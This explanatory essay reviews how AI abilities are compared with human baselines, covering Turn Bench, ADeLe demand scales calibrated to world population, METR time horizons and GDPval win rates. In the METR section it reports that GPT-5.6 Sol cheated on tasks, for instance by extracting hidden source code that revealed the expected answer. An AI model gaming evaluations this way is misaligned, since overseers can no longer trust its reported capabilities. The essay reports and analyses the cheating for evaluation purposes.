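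*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of Turn Bench's two designers, describes the benchmark, which was a winner in the executive functions category. Turn Bench has eight simple games, each with 100 scenarios. In four of them, the player either gathers resources directly or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes partway through. In one run, a version of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, wrote that its investment in a farm was a critical mistake and then continued building.

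The other four games are battles in which the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing alternatives until about turn 13. When the rules then reversed, the model failed to adapt. The designer attributes this behavior to weaknesses in working memory and flexibility. Poor reasoning could have produced the same moves, which shows how hard it is to meet the requirement that a task isolate one ability.

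The human baseline for Turn Bench was five people, who all found the games trivial. This is reasonable evidence that the games are easy for people, but five people are too few for percentiles. Anyone can also play the games online, whereas the framework calls for private tests. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry that needs no human scores because it compares a model's shift schedules with a computed optimum. This measure is criterion-referenced, and people would still have to draw up schedules before it could contribute to a percentile.

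The designer of Turn Bench also worked on metacognition and doubted that a model's stated confidence means much. The designer's alternative was to have the model bet. For example, if a correct answer wins $1 and a wrong one loses $4, answering makes money on average only when the chance of being right is above 80%. If the model answers, we can infer that its confidence is at least 80%, but only if it tries to maximise its expected winnings, which may not be true.

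By December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a profile of a real system in all ten faculties, or results from the representative human sample that the second stage requires. The closest substitutes cover different lists of abilities. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (May 2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, for models that process both text and images. It placed the models at or above the 98th human percentile in verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st in perceptual reasoning.

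The best verbal scores were too close to the top of the percentile scale, and the perceptual scores too close to the bottom, to track further changes. The researchers therefore built new tests whose difficulty extends far beyond human limits. The percentiles also come from an adapted test, so the models did not work under quite the same conditions as the people whose scores set the norms.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) comes closer to the framework's choice of people, as it compares language models with three groups of people who had at least a secondary education. The models outperformed all three groups in nine of 13 cognitive functions but were behind in metacognition and self-awareness. On average, scores spanned 9.44 points among the human groups and 45.27 points among the models. The paper presents this as greater stability among people, but group scores naturally vary less than individual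 scores. A comparison with groups also can't show what percentage of people a model outperforms.

### Objections to the taxonomy

The faculties overlap, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. Psychologists often classify the control of attention as an executive function, and learning is hard to test separately from memory. A system that can't plan will lose marks in both executive functions and problem solving, so two low scores in its profile may reflect a single weakness.

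The framework's treatment of reasoning is also inconsistent. The taxonomy is meant to describe what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses, but the entry for reasoning normally excludes automatic pattern matching, which is a mechanism. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't apply this exclusion directly. New kinds of problem would help, because memorised patterns are less likely to fit them, but success still wouldn't show how the system found its answers.

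It is also unclear how to score abilities that a system lacks by design. Generation, for example, includes control of a body, which a chatbot doesn't have. For perception, Burnell and colleagues say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they give no rule for combining the senses it does have. Conversely, AI systems can read text directly as data, which people can't. As a minimum, they propose that a system should understand a text as well as a person who reads it on a page.

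Social cognition includes persuasion and deception, which Burnell and colleagues note could be considered harmful. A higher percentile is therefore not always desirable. A model that can deceive but refuses to may score poorly on a deception test, because the test would have measured its propensity to deceive rather than its ability. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to study propensities, such as willingness to take risks, separately from cognitive ability.

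*Grownup AGI* questions whether machines with plentiful storage need to forget, an ability the taxonomy lists under memory. Burnell and colleagues had already argued that discarding outdated or irrelevant information makes storage and retrieval more efficient. But a system that kept everything and reliably ignored an old address would serve its user just as well, so a test should reward the correct answer rather than the deletion. The post also argues that requiring mastery of only one language is too low a bar, but that requirement applies only to comprehension, and the taxonomy counts knowledge of other languages under memory.

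Turn Bench's designer has a more basic doubt about whether "cognitive abilities" is the right term for systems that may not have minds. The framework can largely avoid this dispute because it compares only performance. But if models produce similar behaviour in a different way, a task that isolates attention in people may not isolate anything comparable in models.

Burnell and colleagues call the taxonomy a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that it doesn't cover. Some already have senses that people lack, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The taxonomy doesn't list creativity as a separate faculty because its quality is hard to judge objectively, but it does include flexibility and knowledge, which contribute to creativity. They also say that a company must test a system on the work it will do before deploying it. They expect a system that can't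 plan to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle to interact with people, but they acknowledge that researchers haven't yet demonstrated these relationships.

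## Demand scales calibrated to the world population

An item response model estimates difficulty from people's answers, which give little information about an item nobody can solve. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates difficulty from the item itself. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses a language model to rate how much each item demands on 18 dimensions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, preprint, February 2026, revised April) tries to convert those ratings into shares of the world population. If the conversion worked, an evaluator could compare a system's reasoning with its knowledge by how rare each level of ability is among people.

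### Rating what an item demands

Eleven of the 18 dimensions are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension. Five are areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences and everyday life. The other two, atypicality and volume, make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or on the internet. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to read and complete the item. Ten simple additions scored as one item require no more arithmetic skill than a single addition, but they have more volume and give ten chances to make a mistake. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

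For each dimension, a rubric describes six levels of demand, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o one rubric and one item at a time, and asked it to reason step by step before choosing a level. It produced 289,944 ratings for 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that this collection of rated items is called ADeLe. The rubrics are called DeLeAn, and researchers can apply them to any new text item.

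To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items, three people to an item, and then settled their larger disagreements in discussion. The agreement index is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for ratings as scattered as random choices. It averaged 0.83 among the people before the discussion and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o agreed with the group about as well as its members had agreed with one another. By the standard formula for the index, 0.86 on a six-level scale corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 levels. An error of that size is tolerable for sorting items into easy and hard, but serious if each level is meant to represent a tenfold change in the number of people who can solve an item. The human raters also belonged to the team that wrote the rubrics, so outsiders might agree less.

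The latest version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* under the same title. Its supplement adds tests with two other language models as raters and includes the caveat that all such lists of abilities are "culture-laden".

### Reading an ability from a curve

Once the items have ratings, an evaluator can work out a system's ability on each dimension from its success rate at rising levels of demand. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the natural science knowledge of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They exclude every item rated higher on another dimension, because the model might fail it for a different reason. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level on the remaining 3,785 items. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, here 4.3.

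Llama's average accuracy on those items was 62%. If the evaluator counted each of the 699 level 5 items five hundred times, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same. Other models' results don't affect this ability, whereas adding or removing models can change the estimates of an item response model fitted to all of them together.

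A capability profile in ADeLe consists of 18 such abilities, which an evaluator can compare directly with the demands of a task. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Zhou and colleagues report that the ratings predict success on new items well. Among the 15 models they tested, all from early 2025 or earlier, larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, gained most in logic, quantitative reasoning and abstraction, and also in modelling other minds.

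Some of the 18 dimensions overlap. Ratings for conceptualisation (forming and applying new concepts) correlate above 0.8 with those for two other dimensions, so the same items largely determine several scores. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a LessWrong post that applies ADeLe to successive models, notes that no item is rated above 5, which weakens the estimates for the most capable systems. It finds almost linear progress on the scales. Wherever a comparison was possible, models overtook good pupils aged 13 to 14 (roughly the top fifth) in 2023 and 2024. Its results cover only text, without tools, and omit several model families, including Claude.

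Zhou and colleagues make the stronger claim that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. They explain "twice as demanding" as halving the log odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure). But on their fitted S-shaped curve, the log odds are proportional to ability minus demand. For a system with ability 4.3, moving from level 2 to level 4 reduces that difference from 2.3 to 0.3, so the log odds fall to about an eighth of their value rather than half. The curve supports claims about differences between levels, but not about ratios.

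### How many people a level represents

The rubrics describe demands in words, so they do not guarantee that level 3 in logic is as hard for people as level 3 in law. Zhou and colleagues tried to align the dimensions using a rule of thumb. They began with knowledge, where levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From statistics on educational attainment, they judged that about 1 person in 10^(l−1) could solve an item at level l, or about 1 in 100 at level 3. They wrote the other rubrics to match.

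They also give a formal definition, in which 95% of random samples of 10^l people should contain at least one person who solves an item of level l. At level 3, each sample has 1,000 people, so the condition holds if at least 1 in about 330 people can solve the item. The two descriptions are compatible if 1 in 100 people can solve a typical level 3 item and 1 in 330 can solve the hardest.

Romero and colleagues replace the fixed 10 with a base B that can differ between dimensions. A higher base means that success becomes rarer more quickly as the level rises. If p is the share of the world population that solves an item, they give two formulas for its level L:

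L = log_B(√B / p)

L = −log_B(p)

The first formula gives a level 0.5 higher than the second, because the logarithm of √B to base B is 0.5. At B = 10, level 3 means 1 person in 316 by the first formula and 1 in 1,000 by the second. The paper's example ranges, such as 10% to 100% of people for levels between 0 and 1, fit the second formula, although they appear next to the first. The choice of formula doesn't affect the fitted bases, because it shifts every item by the same amount, but it does affect any statement about how rare an ability is. By the original rule of thumb, Llama's level of 4.3 in natural science would correspond to items that 1 person in 2,000 can solve. The figure would be 1 in 6,300 by the first formula and 1 in 20,000 by the second.

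None of these figures is a percentile. If 10% of people answer an item correctly, it might be that a tenth of them always get it right and the rest never do, or that everyone has a one-in-ten chance. A system with a 50% chance on that item would be better at it than 90% of people in the first case and better than everyone in the second.

### Five tests taken by people

To find the bases, Romero and colleagues needed items with known human success rates. They used five public sources and kept only items that people can answer without a picture.

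| Source | Who took the test | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA (international school survey) | 400,000 to 450,000 pupils aged 15, in 57 countries | 64 in mathematics, reading and science |
| TIMSS (international mathematics and science survey) | Pupils of about 9–10 and 13–14, tested in 2003 and 2011 | 300 |
| ICAR (public-domain reasoning tests) | About 97,000 people in the main sample, three quarters of them in the United States | 25 |
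| UK Biobank (health study) | 168,415 British adults, recruited between the ages of 40 and 69 | 13, with a limit of two minutes in total |
| ReliabilityBench (test of language models' reliability) | 189 adults in the United States and Britain | 401 |

The samples are far larger than those used for most human baselines in AI research, but each covers a narrow group of people. Two consist of schoolchildren, and the typical participant in the main ICAR sample was a student in their twenties. The UK Biobank test allowed about nine seconds per question, so a low success rate on a question near the end may mean that people ran out of time. ReliabilityBench supplied the most items but had by far the fewest participants. It accounts for about three quarters of the language models' estimates for the world population.

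Removing items with pictures also limits what the scales cover. They cover spatial reasoning only in problems stated in words, and they don't cover visual perception.

### Language models as estimators of human performance

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of the world's people, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how such a sample would do. Each prompt included the question, a description of the test and the people who took it, and their success rate. The model estimated the chance that a person chosen at random from the world's population in 2025 would answer correctly under similar exam conditions. The researchers instructed it to consider age, health, access to education, forgetting and cognitive decline.

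One PISA question, for example, gives a formula relating the length of a man's pace to the number of steps he takes per minute. Pupils had to calculate the walking speed of someone whose pace is 0.80 metres, and only 19% succeeded. The model had to estimate how adults who left school decades ago, or never attended, would compare with these pupils. Five models made such estimates: GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3. Each received up to 27 rewordings of a prompt, to test whether the phrasing affected the estimates.

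Since the world population's true success rate on an item is unknown, Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem. They told a model how one subgroup had done on an item, such as the women or the older participants, and asked for the success rate of everyone in the same dataset. The alternative is to assume that everyone did as well as the subgroup. The table compares the two approaches, with errors in percentage points.

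| Test | Average error, five models | Average error, copying the subgroup | Correlation, five models | Correlation, copying the subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 | 6.8 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 | not given | 0.76 to 0.83 | not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 | 12.9 | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models cut the error by a third to slightly more than half, which shows that they can make a useful demographic correction. On TIMSS, where the subgroups were countries, they were little help. Only DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-5 Chat had a smaller error than copying the country's own rate, and by less than one point. All five models were worse at ranking the questions by international difficulty than one country's results alone.

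Even the ICAR result tests extrapolation only within a sample. The subgroup was part of the full sample, so the model was given part of the answer. Women, for instance, made up 66% of the main ICAR sample. The people outside the subgroup had also chosen to take the same test. Extrapolating from American students to the whole world means estimating how farmers in their sixties, small children and people who can't read would perform, and none of the validation data contain these groups' true success rates on the same questions.

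The measure of error also understates mistakes on hard items, because it is in percentage points and the levels are logarithms. If the true rate is 50% and a model estimates 53%, the item moves by only 0.03 levels at base 10. If the true rate is 1% and the model estimates 4%, the error is still three points, but the item moves by 0.6 levels. Items that very few people can solve make up the high levels of the scale, which matter most for strong AI systems.

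The five models also disagree about the world population's success rates. Romero and colleagues compared the models' estimates with the success rates of the people who took each test. On ICAR, DeepSeek's estimates were 17 points away from the test-takers' rates on average and Grok 3's were 34 points away, so the two models' estimates must have differed by at least 17 points on average. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek's and GPT-4.1's estimates for PISA differed by at least 20 points on average. Two estimates that differ by 20 points can't both be right. An estimate can be far from the test-takers' rate without being wrong, though, because the world population should do worse than students on many questions.

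The ReliabilityBench results give more reason for concern. For four of the five models, the world estimates correlated with the participants' success rates at only 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4.1. Questions that are hard for Americans and Britons should mostly be hard for other people too, so correlations this low suggest that the four models misjudged the difficulty of many questions.

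### Cultural bias in the estimates

To look for a pattern in the poor TIMSS results, Romero and colleagues sorted countries into two clusters by how well the models had estimated their students' success rates. In the first cluster, which included the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the average correlation between estimated and true success rates was about 0.59. In the second, which included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates gave almost no indication of which questions were harder.

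Romero and colleagues conclude that the method becomes predictably less accurate as cultural distance from the models' training data grows, rather than being "randomly brittle". This is plausible, since language models learn from a great deal of English-language text, but the evidence is weaker than they claim. The procedure sorted countries by the models' performance, so the two clusters were bound to differ in performance, and the cultural interpretation came afterwards. Finland and Singapore don't easily fit the cultural interpretation. Romero and colleagues suggest that the models misjudge the order in which the strongest school systems teach topics, but that is a difference in curriculum and not necessarily in culture.

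Either explanation makes an estimate for the whole world less reliable. Most people live in countries unlike those in the first cluster, so the method works best for a minority of the people it is meant to cover. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that scales presented as universal could be measuring difficulty by the standard of one culture's schooling. Results from a few hundred adults in each of several countries in the second cluster would show how large the bias is, which the subgroup test can't do.

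### Fitting a base for each dimension

With an estimated world success rate for every item, Romero and colleagues could check whether each step on an ADeLe scale really makes success ten times rarer. For each group of dimensions, they kept the items on which no other dimension had a higher rating. They used the first formula with B = 10 to convert the estimated success rates into levels, which they call empirical levels. They then averaged these at each rated level and drew the best straight line through the averages:

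empirical level = intercept + m × rated level

If the original scale were right, the slope m would be 1. In general the base is B = 10^m, so a slope of 0.5 means each step makes success about 3.2 times rarer.

What a level means depends heavily on the base, B. By the second formula, level 3 corresponds to 1 person in B³, which is 1 in 32,768 for volume (B is about 32) and 1 in 133 for knowledge (B is about 5.1). Treating level 3 as equally difficult on both scales would equate something almost nobody can do with something several pupils in a large school could do.

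But this reading omits the intercept, which the paper also reports. The next table shows how much the omission matters. R² is the share of the variation in the averages that the line accounts for, and the last column is calculated from the published slope and intercept.

| Dimension | Base B | R² | Level 3 as 1 in B³ | Level 3 with the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | 0.65 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
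| Attention | 17.19 | 0.86 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2,300 |
| Metacognition | 6.70 | 0.64 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 310 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 0.77 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 270 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.17 | 0.98 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 19 |
| Atypicality | 2.99 | 0.12 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.74 | 0.57 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.60 | 0.43 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 |
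| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 0.67 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 56 |

Including the intercept shrinks the gap between volume and knowledge at level 3 from a factor of about 250 to about 10. It changes the estimate for atypicality by a factor of more than 100. Describing a straight line takes both the base and the intercept, so the last column summarizes the data better, and anyone who uses the calibrated scales should apply both.

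The bases are uncertain because each line is fitted to only a handful of averages. If there are five, the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.64 for the volume slope of 1.50. One standard error either side gives a base between about 7 and 140, which includes the original assumption of 10. For knowledge, the same calculation gives about 3 to 9. The fit for conceptualisation is much tighter, and its base is clearly below 10.

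Romero and colleagues describe bases between 3 and 10 as consistent with the original scale and see no need to change them. But bases within that range can give very different results at the top of the scale. At level 5, a base of 5.08 means about 1 person in 3,400, while a base of 10 means 1 in 100,000.

### Flat and negative slopes

Success is only 2.5 times rarer at level 5 than at level 1 for spatial reasoning, and only 6.6 times rarer for comprehension. Romero and colleagues conclude that the upper levels of these scales are easier than intended, and suggest moving some of those levels down and writing harder items for levels 4 and 5. They may be right, but the data can also produce a flat slope.

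One possible cause is guessing. Every ICAR and UK Biobank item is multiple choice, and someone who guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. The first formula converts a 25% success rate to an empirical level of only 1.1, even if the question should be rated 4. ADeLe has a separate rating for how easily people can guess an answer, but the formula for the empirical level doesn't use it.

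Errors in the ratings also flatten a slope. Items that GPT-4o wrongly places at level 4 are usually easier than true level 4 items, and those it wrongly places at level 1 are usually harder than true level 1 items, so the averages at the two ends move closer together. The choice of tests may flatten the slope further, since school surveys contain few questions that are too hard for almost all pupils. If these explanations are right, open-ended questions with carefully checked ratings would give a steeper slope, which researchers could test without recruiting anyone new.

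The slope for modelling other minds is negative, which would mean that people find the more demanding items easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of items at levels 3 and 4, and leave the dimension out of their list of bases. Their method gives every level the same weight, however few items it contains. This stops the many easy items from dominating the result, but it lets two or three unusual hard items change the slope. The dimension has no conversion to human terms until someone collects more items.

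### The whole world as a reference population

A world baseline includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues admit that this can make "human level" easier to reach than a baseline of healthy, educated adults would. The effect on the bases is probably small. If three in ten people could not attempt a written test, for example, every success rate would fall by the same proportion, so at base 10 every item would move up by about 0.15 levels and the slope would stay the same. Including these people matters more for claims about how many humans can do something. For such claims, an evaluator can still place a narrower group, such as adults with secondary education, on the same scale.

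Romero and colleagues compare their choice of reference to the definition of the metre, which could have been longer or shorter without making anyone's measurements wrong. This defence is fair for a single dimension, because changing the base doesn't alter which of two systems has more knowledge, but not for comparisons between dimensions, which are the reason for calibrating the scales. Romero and colleagues report that current AI ranks higher in knowledge than in other dimensions when compared with people, but they publish no table of AI systems' abilities on the new scales, so readers can't check this.

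Suppose a system has an ability of 4 in knowledge and 3 in volume. On the original scales, it is stronger in knowledge. With the published bases and intercepts, about 1 person in 1,400 can solve items at its knowledge level and about 1 in 2,800 can solve items at its volume level, so it is stronger in volume. If the true base for volume were 7 and the line still passed through the same point at level 2, about 1 person in 600 could solve items at level 3 in volume, and the system would again be stronger in knowledge.

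## Comparison with working professionals

Demand scales give different abilities a common unit by estimating how rare success would be among the world's people. The time a skilled worker needs for a task is easier to measure directly. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, bases its main measure on that time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works. In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, professionals instead choose between a model's finished work and another professional's. Both methods use skilled workers as the reference population and can score different kinds of work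 separately.

### How METR timed people

The original test had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

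METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, with their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. METR's own employees did the tasks that take seconds, using an app with more precise timing. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

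Task lengths are based only on the contractors' successful attempts. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so the recorded times may come from unusually able or lucky people. This would make hard tasks look shorter than they are and understate the models' horizons. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon for the contractors and got only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, that figure would mean that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, had already overtaken the contractors in 2025. Kwa and colleagues reject that comparison because the payment scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on to a task they could finish.

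### From success rates to a horizon

For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. If h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h / t)))

The slope β, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, averages about 0.6 on these tasks, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a four-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour task. It has an 80% chance of completing a task of about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

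This is an item response model in which each task's difficulty is fixed in advance as the logarithm of the time humans take. An AI system's horizon therefore doesn't depend on which other systems METR has tested. But the method assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption using results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

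One possible reason is that, in METR's recordings of 5-to-15-minute tasks, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time makes a task longer without necessarily making it harder for a model.

It is also uncertain how success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, considers whether they fall exponentially, as they would if every minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal mistake. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have a 25% chance of completing a four-hour task, and its 80% horizon would be 39 minutes, about a third as long as its 50% horizon. The measured gap between the two horizons is wider. This could be because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, as METR's do. GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon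 of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, always failed at another third and had varying results on the rest.

### Horizons in different domains

To see whether software was typical, METR applied the same kind of curve to existing benchmarks in other domains, using results up to early 2025.

| Kind of work | Time horizon | Doubling time |
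|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

These results form a rough and very uneven capability profile across kinds of work. The fiftyfold gap between mathematics and computer use is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because much of it falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that extra human time adds little difficulty. However, their result comes from METR's own tasks and may not hold for computer use.

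The human baseline also differs between rows. For competition mathematics, a METR researcher estimated how long each question would take a contestant who could rank in roughly the top 250 in the United States. For OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, METR adjusted the length of recorded demonstrations because people completed only 72% of the tasks.

In an experiment with four programming jobs on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One job was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer took five minutes and a contractor took 93, while models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts. Four jobs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but using maintainers' times as the baseline could clearly make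 a model's measured time horizon several times shorter.

In some domains, time is a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure means little because a question about a long film may depend on only a few moments of it. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. Ord objects more broadly that AI fails at some spatial tasks that take people moments and quickly does other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

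AI systems have become much better at using computers since that comparison. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of the benchmark. If every task took a person two minutes, which is about typical, that score would correspond to a horizon of about nine minutes on METR's curve. A much longer horizon would be hard to demonstrate with such short tasks.

### The longest tasks

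METR's software tasks have become too short as well. METR (2026) introduced a larger set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of those have measured human times. The Decoder reports that just five of the set's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR now warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

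Estimates were imprecise even before that point. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the errors are partly shared, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score. Even so, METR considers it pointless to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

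GPT-5.6 Sol added a problem that a larger set of tasks would not solve. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
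|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is the most useful for judging how far the model can be trusted to do a task as instructed. But it may understate ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to do the work honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and relied instead on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

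### GDPval and blind grading

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each. GPT-4o classified every task of an occupation as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its work, weighted by importance and frequency, was digital. This produced 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. The *GDPval* poster lists lawyers, software developers, film editors, concierges and registered nurses among them.

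Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, at least 30 for each occupation. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The published results use 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. Half of those take a professional five hours or more.

To grade the work, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The blinding is imperfect because models have recognisable habits. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

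Two graders of the same product agreed 71% of the time, by an index that gives half credit when one calls a tie and the other doesn't. That is modest, since choosing between the model and the human by coin toss would give 50%. Agreement was higher for weaker models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to their work being easier to tell apart from the human's. Some of that increase arises simply because weaker models lose most comparisons. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who independently chose at random with those odds would agree 78% of the time. When other experts re-examined work on which GPT-5 had lost, about 23% of their ratings favoured the model. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence about a piece of work, though averages over hundreds of comparisons can still be informative.

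### Win rates over time and by occupation

The share of comparisons that models win or tie has risen quickly. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives 13.7% for GPT-4o, released in 2024. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share in the original paper, at 47.6%, ahead of OpenAI's own models. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives 70.9% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI later reported 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

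This measure counts every tie in the model's favour, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the model equals the professionals. If a model and a professional were equally good and tied 20% of the time, the model would win or tie 60% of comparisons. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, which puts it well past any plausible threshold for equality.

Newer models have since appeared, but their available results use a different scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, adapted the tasks and rates models by Elo, the system used in chess. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that it would win about 44% of their comparisons. It took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have lost points by stopping early. The gap between two models' Elo ratings doesn't show how either compares with a professional.

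The original results vary widely by occupation. In some occupations every model had a low win rate, while in others several were near parity with the professionals. The best models came closest to parity in the government, retail and wholesale trade sectors. The sector figures are more reliable than the occupational ones, which rest on five tasks each. Each model attempted a task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had 45 comparisons per occupation. If these were all independent, a 50% win rate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If all nine comparisons on a task had the same result, the margin would be about 44 points. The actual margin is somewhere between, so a profile with a bar for each of the 44 occupations would be quite noisy.

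### Two units

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which a model succeeds half the time. A win rate compares the quality of a model's finished work with that of a professional's. A program that passes METR's automatic check counts as a success even if a professional would have written it more elegantly. In GDPval, a usable report counts as a loss if the professional's was better, and experts most often described GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but subpar.

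The two measures also have different limits. METR runs out of long tasks, while a win rate cannot exceed 100%, however much better the model becomes. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their measure has no upper limit because work from stronger models could replace the human work in the comparison. That would extend the scale but remove the human baseline.

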